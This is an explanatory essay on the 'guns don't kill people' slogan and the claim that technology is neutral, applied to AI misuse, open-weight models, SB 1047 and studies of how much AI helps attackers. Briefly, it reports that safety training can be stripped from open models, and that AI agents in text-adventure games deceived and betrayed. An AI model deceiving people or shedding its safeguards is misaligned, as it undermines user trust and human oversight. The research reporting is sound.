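# "Guns Don't Kill People" and the Claim That Technology Is Neutral in Debates over AI Misuse

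## What does the slogan claim, and how is it used about AI?

"Guns don't kill people, people kill people" is a slogan of the American gun-rights movement, in use since at least 1959. People who repeat it usually mean that a gun is an inert object and the shooter is to blame for a shooting, so they conclude that the law should punish criminals and not restrict guns. People also apply this reasoning to other technologies. Since about 2023, some AI developers and commentators have used it to oppose rules on AI models and to oppose holding the companies that build them liable for misuse (the deliberate use of a tool to cause harm).

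### Where the slogan comes from

The argument is older than the slogan's exact words. The historian Patrick Charles told Zielin, in *Vote Gun*, that when New York began requiring permits for handguns under the Sullivan Act of 1911, the editors of several sporting magazines attacked the law for going too far. The printed evidence for the exact words starts decades later, though some accounts date the slogan to that fight.

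A fuller early version comes from Karl Frederick, a New York lawyer who later became president of the National Rifle Association (NRA). In *Pistol Regulation*, a series for the NRA's magazine, Frederick (1930) wrote that Cain killed Abel without a pistol, and that anyone who wants to kill can find a razor, an ax, poison or bare fists. He thought calling every pistol owner a "potential murderer" was as silly as saying the same of a housewife with a bread knife. He estimated that more than 98 percent of American pistols served legitimate purposes, but admitted that nobody had statistics. He wrote, "The harm, however, originates in the user and not in the tool," and concluded that the cure for crime lay in morals, education, better detection and surer punishment. Yet he granted that keeping pistols away from criminals would do some good, and the series presented a draft firearms act for the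 states to adopt.

In *Guns don't kill people—people kill people*, the word historian Barry Popik reports that the earliest exact wording he found is in an Associated Press story of 31 May 1959 about television Westerns and gun sales. The slogan's first known speaker, according to Popik, was Fred Roff, president of the gun maker Colt, who used it to explain why the company wanted guns to reach only people who know how to use them safely. Opponents of gun control soon took it up. By December 1963, a newspaper reader in Nebraska was calling it a "tiresome refrain" and asking why, on that reasoning, anyone should control the sale of poison.

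In July 1968 an Oregon newspaper ran an advertisement against new federal gun laws that printed the slogan directly above another one, "When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns". In *When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns*, Popik traced the second slogan to a bumper sticker from December 1967. The NRA never made "Guns don't kill people" an official slogan, but its members took it up and its publications still defend it. In June 2026 NRA Women put it first among the true sayings in *4 Gun Sayings That Are Absolutely True … and 3 That Aren’t*, arguing that guns, like kitchen knives and chainsaws, do only what people make them do.

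### A true sentence that decides very little

Taken literally, the slogan is correct, because a gun does nothing until somebody uses it. After the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the ethicist David DeCosse conceded this but pointed out in *Time to Re-Think a Bad Slogan* that "no one is saying that the gun does the killing itself." If he is right, the two sides disagree about something other than the literal claim.

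Dennis Henigan, a lawyer and gun-control advocate, explained why the slogan persuades people. "Guns don't kill people" sounds false until the listener hears "people kill people", which nobody can deny and which seems to make the first half true. Henigan (2016), in *Here's Why the NRA's Favorite Gun Slogan is Complete Baloney*, then applied the same reasoning to cars. A parked car is harmless, and careless or lawless drivers cause many crashes. American states still test and license drivers before they go on the road, and the federal government sets safety standards for cars. Cars need people to do harm, but that is no reason to rely only on punishing bad drivers.

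The comparison with cars does not prove that governments should license gun owners, either. The NRA has replied that nobody needs a license to own a car or to drive it on private land. Henigan had to answer with facts about risk, pointing out that very few car accidents happen on the owner's property, while many gun accidents and suicides happen at home. The slogan is irrelevant to that argument, which is about how guns do damage.

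### Four claims

People who use the slogan in earnest mean more than its literal content, and different people can use it to make at least four distinct claims.

- The neutrality thesis, which is a claim about value: a technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and people can judge only its uses. The philosopher Joseph Pitt has defended this view.
- The causal claim: the tool makes no real difference to how much harm people do, because a determined person would find another way. In gun debates, according to Zimring and Hawkins (1990), in *Firearms and Assault*, this takes the form that human nature would keep the homicide rate where it is whatever the law did about guns.
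- The responsibility claim: only the person who misuses a tool answers for the harm, not its maker or seller. Congress wrote much of this into law for guns in 2005, in the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA).
- The policy claim: rules should target harmful uses and users, not the tool or its maker. Henigan recalls a congressional hearing at which a senator asked Charlton Heston, then president of the NRA, what Congress could do about violent crime. Heston answered, "Punish criminals, Senator."

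A person can accept some of these claims and reject others, as a kitchen knife shows. Most people would call the knife neutral, since it is mostly used to prepare food. Someone who agrees can still think the causal claim is false of knives, because when two drunk men fight in a kitchen, one of them may die only because a knife was within reach. The same person may accept the responsibility claim, because it would be strange to sue the knife's maker, but reject the policy claim and support the English law that forbids shops to sell kitchen knives to children. Supporting that law doesn't require believing that knives are evil or that their makers are guilty. The responsibility claim is also harder to accept for a shopkeeper who sold a knife to a customer shouting about stabbing his brother than for a factory that made ten thousand knives.

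Gun advocates sometimes undercut the causal claim while defending another. Right after likening guns to kitchen knives, NRA Women praises the gun for letting a weaker person resist a stronger one "in a way that no other tool does nearly as effectively." That may well be true, but if a gun adds that much to what a defender can do, it presumably adds something to what an attacker can do too, which makes the causal claim harder to defend.

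The next three sections test the neutrality thesis, the causal claim and the responsibility claim in turn. The policy claim relies on these three, so each test is also relevant to it.

### Open-weight and closed models

What an AI developer can do about misuse depends a good deal on how it offers its model. A model such as the ones behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds. If the developer publishes the file, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and modify it. Users of a closed model don't get the file but send requests to the developer's service and receive answers, so the developer can monitor use and withdraw access.

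A gun maker has usually lost track of a gun long before anyone fires it at a person, but the provider of a closed model is still involved when misuse happens, because its own computers produce each answer. This is why a legal scholar could ask in Fortune (2026) whether an AI company that notices warning signs in a user's conversations has a duty to alert the authorities. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), a group of 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on 3 December 2026. Among other safeguards, they asked that humans review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams.

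Nobody can do that for a copy of an open-weight model on a stranger's computer. The developer's one big decision is whether to release the model, and it cannot undo a release. Training the model to refuse harmful requests helps only up to a point, since anybody can download the weights and train the refusals away, as the blogger Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). The open-weight developer therefore looks more like the gun maker than the closed provider does, which may be part of why the gun-rights vocabulary has caught on mainly in arguments over open weights.

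### Motors, blenders and SB 1047

In July 2023, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued against regulating the development of AI models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard (2023) wrote that when someone builds a general-purpose tool and someone else does wrong with it, "the tool-maker doesn't get in trouble." Howard wanted the law to treat AI models like pens and computers, by regulating their use but not their development. Relying on the literal reading of the slogan, Howard argued that models cannot cause harm until somebody uses them, so developing one cannot be a harmful activity. Henigan's parked car is a fair reply to that step. Howard's other main argument, which does not depend on the slogan, is that if the law lets the public use powerful AI only through restricted services, the few organizations that hold the full models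 gain a dangerous amount of power over everyone else.

The best-known version came a year later, in a fight over a California bill. SB 1047 would have required safety assessments and a shutdown capability for large AI models, and would have exposed their builders to liability if someone used a model to cause harm on the scale of $500 million in damage. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, objected that no builder could guarantee that its model would never be used this way. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) distinguished a technology, which people can apply in many ways, from an application, which meets a particular need. An electric motor is a technology, and a blender, dialysis machine or guided bomb that contains one is an application. Ng argued that if the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful, and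 people would lose the useful applications as well as the harmful ones. He concluded that regulators should regulate applications rather than the technology.

Ng makes a policy claim, with a claim about responsibility attached, and it is more careful than the slogan. Ng concedes in the letter that nobody knows how to build a model that people cannot adapt for harmful purposes, and that users can strip the safety training from open models and trick closed ones. Ng also allows for banning whole classes of application, including some munitions. A gun is itself an application in this sense, a product for a particular purpose, so someone could accept everything in the letter and still favor strict gun control.

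A chatbot is harder to classify. A bare set of weights resembles the motor, but a finished service that answers questions from the public looks much more like the blender, and Ng's principle would then permit rules on it. The motor comparison also works partly because most of a guided bomb's deadliness comes from the explosive, which the motor maker does not supply. Applying the comparison to AI assumes that a model contributes as little to an attack as a motor does to a bomb, which is a factual question.

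Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, saying it was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Ng welcomed the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) and repeated that the bill's basic mistake was to regulate technology. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their approach to catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It has no shutdown requirement, and it penalizes developers for breaking these duties, not for users' misuse. But the duties apply however the models are used, so California did end up regulating the technology in Ng's sense, though only lightly.

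### Gun-rights language in 2026

By 2026, some people were applying the gun debate's phrases directly to AI. Scott Alexander reported on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that supporters of open-weight models argue that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI," because bad people will get the models anyway and good people can use them for defense. More than a hundred companies had backed open weights in a public letter the month before. Alexander called himself neutral on open weights, but he expected criminals to use the models for hacking and thought governments would ban them after the first serious damage.

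Two commentators applied the slogan's reasoning to a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025, whose accused gunman had consulted ChatGPT. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) relies on the causal claim, arguing that a basic internet search would have supplied the same information and that a motivated criminal would not give up because a chatbot refused to answer. The gun-rights writer Cam Edwards focused more on responsibility in Bearing Arms' *Is AI a Killer's Best Friend?* (2026). He admitted that suing OpenAI was different from suing gun makers, because a chatbot that offers advice on an attack is "worlds apart" from a company that makes a gun, and a human who gave such advice might face criminal charges. Edwards still blamed only the killer, because the intention to kill came from a human mind. His concession seems to me more interesting than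 his conclusion, since a gun-rights writer has every reason to find the two cases alike.

People usually defend technological freedom under the First Amendment, which protects speech. *OSD 384* (2026), from the pro-gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense, argues that the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, is a better fit for AI, drones and other technology that is becoming more dangerous. The newsletter reads the amendment as favoring the spread of dangerous technology to many people, on the expectation that the good effects will take care of the bad ones. It wants people to think of making, selling, buying and owning AI in the same way. The argument is political, and the newsletter cites no court that has extended the amendment to software. It also drops most of the slogan, since it grants that AI is dangerous and keeps only the policy claim, which it bases on liberty instead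 of on the harmlessness of tools.

### The same comparison in favor of restrictions

People who want tighter control of AI compare it with guns too. In January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck packed with explosives, which blew up outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition rounds and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Lazzaro (2025), in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, likened the dispute that followed to America's long-running one about guns, and took it as a reason to discuss the responsibility of AI developers.

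Lazzaro accepted that the information was already on the internet, but argued that a chatbot makes information easier to get and that the difficulty of finding it sometimes protects people. OpenAI said that the chatbot had warned against harmful or illegal activities. The police had released the questions but not the answers, so the case could not show how much ChatGPT had helped. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Lazzaro that AI differs from earlier tools with good and bad uses because its makers cannot predict what it will produce and their methods for keeping it safe are "much too limited and brittle."

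A few months later, Lee (2025), in *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?*, proposed governing the most capable open models "like weapons, not widgets." Lee thought the gun comparison made open models look easier to control than they are, since authorities can track a firearm and revoke a license, but nobody can recall a released model. The post was a student's draft and drew no comments, so it shows little more than that both camps could use the comparison.

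The word-for-word AI version of the slogan also comes from a critic. After the Florida State shooting, The 21st Century Principal (2026), a small education blog, asked whether society really wanted humanlike AI with immunity based on "AI doesn't kill people; people kill people." OpenAI defended itself more narrowly, saying that ChatGPT was "not responsible for this terrible crime" and had provided only factual information available from public sources, according to an NPR report that Slashdot reposted.

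## Can a tool carry values of its own?

The general public and many engineers take the neutrality thesis for granted, while most philosophers of technology reject it. The main exception is Joseph Pitt, who defended it in a 2014 essay, "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill." If Pitt is right, nobody can fault a gun or an AI model itself, however badly people use it.

### Pitt's argument

For Pitt, a value is a person's or group's endorsement of some state of affairs, and it moves them to act. He is also a pragmatist, which means roughly that he thinks a distinction is empty unless it makes a practical difference. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller reduces Pitt's argument to two premises: if an artifact carries values in any interesting sense, people must be able to identify them from the artifact, and people can't do this. Pitt concludes that the values must belong to the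 people around the artifact.

Pitt looks for values in the blueprint of a highway overpass that somebody supposedly designed to keep out buses full of Black passengers. The blueprint gives both the clearance and the depth of the roadbed as numbers, and nothing on it distinguishes a number chosen out of prejudice from one chosen for engineering reasons. He doesn't find values in the finished bridge either. He sees bricks and stones there, and asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

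The same object also means different things to different people. The football stadium at Virginia Tech may mean prestige to the university's president and a professional career to the players, and Pitt sees no way to say whose values it contains. An object's effects are not a reliable guide to its values either, because low overpasses might have led a manufacturer to sell lower buses, which would have taken the unwanted visitors to the beach anyway. Pitt grants that engineers weigh things like cost against safety, so their values influence what they build. But he thinks that saying this about technology adds nothing, because values influence every human decision.

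A moral worry underlies Pitt's position. He thinks that people who find values in machines are looking for something other than themselves to blame. He writes, "Machines don't make you do anything," and he takes this to be the truth in the slogan "Guns don't kill people."

### Function and design

Miller objects that if a value is somebody's endorsement, as Pitt defines it, then no object could ever contain one, and the question is settled before anyone examines an actual artifact. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. Under his test, an artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if those features have no other reasonable justification.

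City benches with high bars between the seats seem to pass Miller's test. The bars stop homeless people from lying down, and it is hard to see what else would justify them. But a city could reply that the bars help old people stand up. If that were a good enough reason for their height and spacing, the benches would fail the test.

Guns are harder to classify. *How guns change people* (2012) points out that a person could throw a gun like a Frisbee or dig with it. Hardly anybody does, because guns are designed for other uses. Most are built to fire a bullet hard and accurately enough to wound or kill. But hunters, police officers and frightened householders want that ability for reasons many people accept. Miller's test can show that a gun's design favors lethal force, but not that the gun embodies a bad value.

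Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees with Miller's conclusion but thinks Pitt can answer several of Miller's arguments. Miller says that values in objects are often effective because nobody notices them. Pitt can grant that, since a value that is hard to identify can still be identified. Miller also says that a danger sign promotes safety only if it has the right physical properties, such as reflecting headlights without distracting drivers. Pitt can grant that too, and still say that the metal and paint don't care whether anybody crashes.

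Heyndels thinks the real mistake is to treat an artifact as a mere physical object. A hammer's mass and dimensions leave out its purpose, and without knowing that purpose, nobody could call it a good or bad hammer. Biologists can find out what hearts are for, and historians can find out what buildings are for by checking sources and weighing rival explanations. Once researchers know what an artifact was made to do, and that people mostly use it that way, they can judge its purpose morally. On this account, sea dikes embody a good value and the gas chambers of the Holocaust embody an evil one.

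Later uses can change whether a tool counts as carrying a value. By most accounts Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but it stayed in production partly because people used it to kill. Heyndels also allows that a tool can carry values nobody intended. A widely watched 2009 video showed an HP camera tracking a white woman's face but not a Black man's, and Heyndels argues that such technology goes against fairness even if its designers meant no harm.

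Pitt could still reply that Heyndels holds the same view as he does in different words, since Heyndels traces the values in artifacts back to human intentions or culpable carelessness and says that people are the proper targets of blame. But they disagree about whether a design can itself be judged morally, or only the people who made it and use it. Miller thinks the difference matters because objects outlast their makers. Engineers could have originally built the New York subway for wheelchair users, but making it accessible now would mean digging up much of it, whatever New Yorkers now think about disability.

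Heyndels reads the neutrality thesis as the claim that artifacts *cannot* embody values. A single good counterexample refutes that claim, and the gas chambers are probably one. But most tools could still be neutral, so showing that guns or AI models embody values takes a separate argument for each.

### Bridges, tomatoes and bombs

Pitt took his overpass example from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) by the political theorist Langdon Winner, who was more interested in power than in good and evil. Winner argued that some designs settle a dispute in a community before anyone uses them. The builder Robert Moses gave Long Island's parkways about two hundred low overpasses, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. Relying on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, Winner said that Moses wanted to block twelve-foot buses, and so keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from his park at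 Jones Beach.

In *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged nearly every part of this story. He traced it to two interviews in Caro's book, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a regional planner who noticed the low bridges decades later. American parkways banned buses and trucks, with one exception near Washington, so Moses could hardly have let buses in even if he had wanted to. Higher bridges would have cost much more. People could also reach the Long Island beaches by other routes.

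The historical argument over Robert Moses's low bridges has continued. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, compared the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on earlier parkways and found Moses's substantially lower, averaging 107.6 inches eastbound, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*. On the other side, the Manhattan Institute reports that the historian Ken Jackson attributes the low height to cost, and that a bus company published a schedule of daily services to Jones Beach in 1937.

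Moses's motive therefore remains uncertain, which makes the bridges a poor basis for a theory. The case against Pitt doesn't need them, because even an imaginary counterexample refutes a claim about what artifacts cannot do. Joerges objects more generally that the power lies in the rules about who may use a road, and only rarely in the shape of the structure. A ban on buses, for example, keeps them out whatever the height of the bridges. Miller's point about durability is probably the best reply, since a legislature can repeal a ban quickly, while the bridge would remain.

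Winner's other main example is a mechanical tomato harvester, developed by researchers at the University of California, that cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who thought this was a plot. Every farmer who used the machine could have had good intentions, and the small growers would still have gone out of business. The harvester is therefore a better objection than the bridges to the view that we can judge only how a technology is used, though a defender of neutrality might blame the university's research priorities instead.

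Winner also described technologies that require a particular form of authority, or at least fit it much better than other forms. The atom bomb is his clearest example, because any state that owns one, democratic or not, needs a strict chain of command to control it. Nuclear power is a less clear case. If reactors ran on recycled plutonium, governments would have to guard it against theft, and Winner feared that they would use background checks, wiretaps and covert surveillance to do so. Advocates of solar power make the weaker claim that it suits local democratic control without requiring it.

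Some of the argument over open-weight AI models has this form. Howard warned that restricting access would give a few organizations dangerous power, which is an objection to how the technology is arranged, regardless of how anyone uses the models. That objection is in tension with Howard's other claim, that a model can do no harm until somebody uses it.

### How tools change what people do

A tool can make a moral difference even if it carries no values of its own. The historian Melvin Kranzberg's first law is that "Technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral." He explained in 1986 that technical developments often have consequences far beyond their purpose, and that the same technology can have quite different results in different circumstances. One of his examples was the insecticide DDT, which Western countries banned because it harmed wildlife, while India kept using it because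 it saved people from malaria.

Pitt could accept all of that. The chemical is the same in both places, but the threat from mosquitoes differs, and so does what people can do without. In Schatzberg and Vinsel's *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (2018), Eric Schatzberg took the law to mean that technology, as a form of human action, is full of human values. But he conceded that Kranzberg's own explanation seems to amount to little more than the claim that actions have unintended consequences. That claim is weaker than Miller's or Heyndels's, and it is compatible with the neutrality thesis.

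The philosopher David Morrow argued that tools can change what people do by reducing the time, money or effort an act takes. A woman who lives three hours from New York may settle for her local theater. If a fast train cuts the journey to under an hour, she may go to Broadway instead, even though her tastes haven't changed. Modern fishing equipment similarly makes it easier for crews with ordinary motives to catch fish, and together they take more than the stock can sustain. Morrow counts a technology as neutral only if its bad effects come from users who are vicious or ignorant, so the fishing equipment isn't neutral by his definition. John Danaher, who discussed the argument for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, was only partly persuaded, because a crew that knows what it is doing to the fish seems to deserve some blame.

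Morrow's definition gives an odd result for guns. A murder doesn't count against a gun's neutrality, because the murderer has vicious preferences, but it does count against neutrality when neighbors who aren't vicious each buy a gun because the others have. The mechanism in Morrow's argument is more useful for understanding misuse. If a gun makes killing quicker and easier, some people may kill who otherwise would not have, though whether that happens is a question of fact.

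The French thinker Bruno Latour considered it a mistake to ask whether the person or the gun does the killing. In his account, the person and the gun act as a combination, which can have a goal that the person lacked before. Someone who wanted only to hurt an enemy may want to kill once armed. "You are different with a gun in your hand," Latour wrote, and Reid (2022) uses the line in *A Philosophy of Gun Violence* to argue that guns are not neutral.

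Personal experience supports this only sometimes. Miller quotes Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that he would sooner or later pull the trigger. Miller himself carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. DeCosse's more cautious claim, that having a gun can incline people to act in certain ways without compelling them, fits both men. Latour's idea that person and gun form a combined actor also gives little help in assigning blame, since a court can imprison only the person.

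### Models trained toward written values

An ordinary gun fires for whoever pulls the trigger, but a chatbot can refuse a request. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, use this kind of difference to challenge the claim that technology is neutral. Pitt ties values to making decisions, which a bridge doesn't do. But an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal without constant human direction, ranks its options and picks one, and its designers can build moral considerations into the ranking.

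Pan and colleagues had AI agents play 134 text adventure games and counted acts such as killing, stealing and deception. One agent was trained only to collect achievements, so nothing discouraged it from a killing that earned one. Another version had an "artificial conscience," a language model that rated how immoral each possible action was and made the agent less likely to choose the worst ones. This version behaved better in ten categories but worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. Agents based on GPT-4 also behaved better when instructed to be good, except that they deceived slightly more.

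The GPT-4 result is weak evidence against Pitt. The same model behaved differently because somebody typed different instructions, so he could say that the values came from how the model was used. Training is a better test, because it shapes the model before anyone uses it. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution, which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Both companies train their models to follow these documents, which rule out some kinds of help, such as with building biological weapons, whatever the user says. Miller had already argued that design documents can reveal the values in a product. His example was a game for teaching girls to program, whose designers listed autonomy and gender equity as guiding values.

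Pitt could ask his question about the blueprint again, since nobody can point to the number in a model's weights that is honesty. He could add that the documents record what a company's staff value, and that a company can write down a value and fail to instill it. Those are fair points, but they don't explain a refusal very well. When a model refuses a request, usually no employee of the developer is involved at that moment, and the refusal comes from the way the developer trained the model. Pitt can still say that the value belongs to the developer, but it is harder to say that people can judge only how a tool is used when the tool's design has prevented a use.

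Swoboda and Lauwaert claim only that an agent can represent moral considerations and act on them, which does not require the model to care about anything. A cash machine, by contrast, reports accurate balances without representing honesty.

People can remove an open-weight model's refusals, but that doesn't mean the original model was neutral. A bench with bars that keep people from lying down isn't neutral either, even though someone could saw the bars off. The modified model also reflects a design choice, because somebody has trained it further to do whatever anyone asks.

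The objection is a better reason to doubt that these values matter than to doubt that they exist. Miller cared about values in artifacts because they last, and a value that a stranger can delete doesn't last the way concrete does. On Heyndels's account, what most users do also matters. If most people who download a model run it as released, its trained values still describe it fairly, but not if most people remove those values first. It is more accurate to say that a closed model carries its developer's values, because its users can't retrain it at will. The developer of an open-weight model shouldn't take much credit for refusals that it expects people to remove.

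### What makers answer for

If the neutrality thesis is false, makers can no longer say that a design is beyond moral criticism because everything depends on the user. This excuse is common, though Miller's example of it is extreme. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself at Nuremberg as a man concerned only with technical matters. He later admitted that he had exploited technicians who thought their work was morally neutral. An AI developer makes a choice that others can criticize when it decides what its model will refuse, or decides not to set any limits. Heyndels would also criticize designers for unintended harm that they should have foreseen.

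A maker's bad design does not make the user less responsible. Pitt feared that killers would blame their guns, but the maker and the shooter can both be responsible for the same death.

That a tool carries values also doesn't mean its makers should withhold it. Miller does argue that nobody should build death-camp furnaces, even to fight a plague of zombies, because they are evil in themselves. He says a believer in neutrality would instead have to weigh their good uses against their bad ones. But few technologies are anything like these furnaces. A sea dike carries values too, and the Dutch were right to build theirs. Danaher points out that technology can also bias people toward good conduct, for example by making it easier to check that everyone keeps to an agreement.

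It may be right to supply a police force with a gun designed to kill. It may also be right to release an open-weight model with weak safeguards, if it helps a great many people and adds little to what criminals can already do. And it can be wrong to hand over a perfectly neutral tool, such as a kitchen knife, to a customer who is shouting threats.

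## Does the tool change how much harm is done, and is AI like a gun in this?

The causal claim is that a determined person would find another way. Researchers have been testing this claim about guns against records of real attacks for more than fifty years. The evidence on AI is much newer, and most of it concerns outdated models.

### Intent and caliber

In *Patterns in Criminal Homicide* (1958), the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang argued that taking away the gun would prevent few shooting deaths, because the killer would use another weapon. About one in six people shot by criminals dies. If Wolfgang was right, these victims die mainly because their attackers were more determined to kill than the attackers of those who survive.

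The law professor Franklin Zimring tested this idea on police records from Chicago. In 1968 he found that gun attacks were about five times as deadly as knife attacks. Wolfgang's defenders could answer that people who mean to kill choose guns, so in 1972 Zimring compared shootings by the size of the bullet. The fatal and nonfatal cases involved similar people in similar quarrels, but larger bullets killed more often. Zimring concluded that many survivors had been lucky. Researchers now use the term "instrumentality effect" for the weapon's influence on whether the victim of an assault dies, apart from the attacker's intent.

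In *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*, Braga and Cook (2018) repeated the test with better records from Boston. They compared 220 people who died in criminal shootings between 2010 and 2014 with a random sample of 291 who survived. Police knew the gun's caliber, roughly the width of its bullet, in 367 of these cases. The odds of death were 2.3 times as high with a medium-caliber gun as with a small one, and 4.5 times as high with a large one. If every shooter had used a small-caliber gun and nothing else had changed, their model predicts 39.5 percent fewer gun homicides.

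This result would mean little if more determined killers chose bigger guns. Braga and Cook found no sign of this. Caliber had no significant relation to the motive, the number of shots, or the number and location of wounds, though they acknowledge that police files may not fully capture a shooter's determination. The study doesn't make intent irrelevant. Sixty-five percent of those who died had more than one wound, compared with 27 percent of survivors, and some of that difference probably reflects how badly the shooter wanted to kill. But the causal claim is true only if the weapon makes no real difference, and in Boston it seems to have made a large one.

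### Do attackers switch weapons?

A study of calibers can't show what people would do if they had no gun. Braga and Cook cite a 2018 RAND survey that asked gun policy experts what share of prevented gun homicides would instead be committed by other means. The median answer was 90 percent among experts who favored permissive gun laws and 20 percent among those who favored restrictive ones. This difference may explain much of their disagreement over policy.

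Studies of gun laws can partly test whether the tool changes how much harm is done. If attackers switched weapons, a law could reduce gun homicides and leave total homicides unchanged. RAND, a research organization, has spent a decade grading the evidence from such studies. Its highest grade is "supportive," followed by "moderate" and "limited." Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, reports that RAND's latest review found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce total homicides. The evidence that they reduce total suicides is only limited, so switching is harder to rule out for suicides. RAND (2026) also found that household gun ownership is associated with 60 percent of the variation in suicide rates between states, though this correlation can't establish the cause.

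Gun-rights supporters reply that a "good guy with a gun" can stop an attacker, so more guns in public may save lives. The best evidence comes from studies of shall-issue laws, which require officials to give a concealed-carry permit to anyone who meets basic criteria. According to Napoletano, RAND finds supportive evidence that these laws increase total homicides, gun homicides and violent crime. Armed bystanders may still save people in particular cases, and RAND sees large gaps in the research on defensive gun use. The Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public* notes that most studies group shall-issue laws with newer laws that require no permit, so the evidence on the newer laws is less clear.

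### Marginal risk

The causal claim requires that attacks with the tool be deadlier than attacks with the best substitute. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people each carry out one attack, which kills with probability 0.20 if they use the tool and 0.05 if they use the substitute. If all 100 have the tool, the expected number of deaths is 100 × 0.20 = 20. If a law denies the tool to half of them and they use the substitute instead, the expected number falls to 50 × 0.20 + 50 × 0.05 = 12.5.

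Every attacker in this example is determined, and those without the tool all use a substitute. The law still prevents 7.5 deaths because the substitute is less deadly. The number of deaths would stay at 20 only if the substitute also killed with probability 0.20.

A tool's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. In this example it is 15 deaths, because the 100 attackers kill 20 people with the tool and would kill 5 using only substitutes. The example holds the number of attackers fixed, but more people may try if a tool makes attacks easier, as Morrow's argument about costs suggests. Defensive uses of the tool would lower the figure.

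People who assess AI models use the same idea. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats an open model as adding little risk if it only does what cheap, accessible tools can already do, but says that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines. The choice of baseline matters a great deal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI company Reflection used a hypothetical bioweapons planning exercise to test whether its new model helped novices more than an existing one, Kimi K3. The trial was too small for statistically significant results and involved no laboratory work.

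Even a much larger trial of this kind could miss a gradual rise. Suppose each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points over the previous one. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but after ten releases the chance has gone up by twenty points.

### What AI has added so far

Reason argued that in the Florida State shooting, an internet search would have done as well as ChatGPT. Biologists have tested a similar claim by giving some novices internet access and others internet access plus AI.

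*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

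The trial had nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

AI helped much more when the work stayed on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Many people attributed the gap between the two studies to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that can't be learned from text.

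Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this was only part of the explanation. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND read the laboratory participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the researchers expect a new trial could find a larger effect.

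The models in both studies date from around the middle of 2025, so they are about a year and a half old. Scott Alexander estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones. If that is roughly right, anyone can now download a better model than the novices used. The laboratory result is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models helped beginners little, but it is weak evidence about today's models.

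The evidence on cyberattacks comes from real incidents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models" or with model access bought from illegal resellers. The agency added that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new capability.

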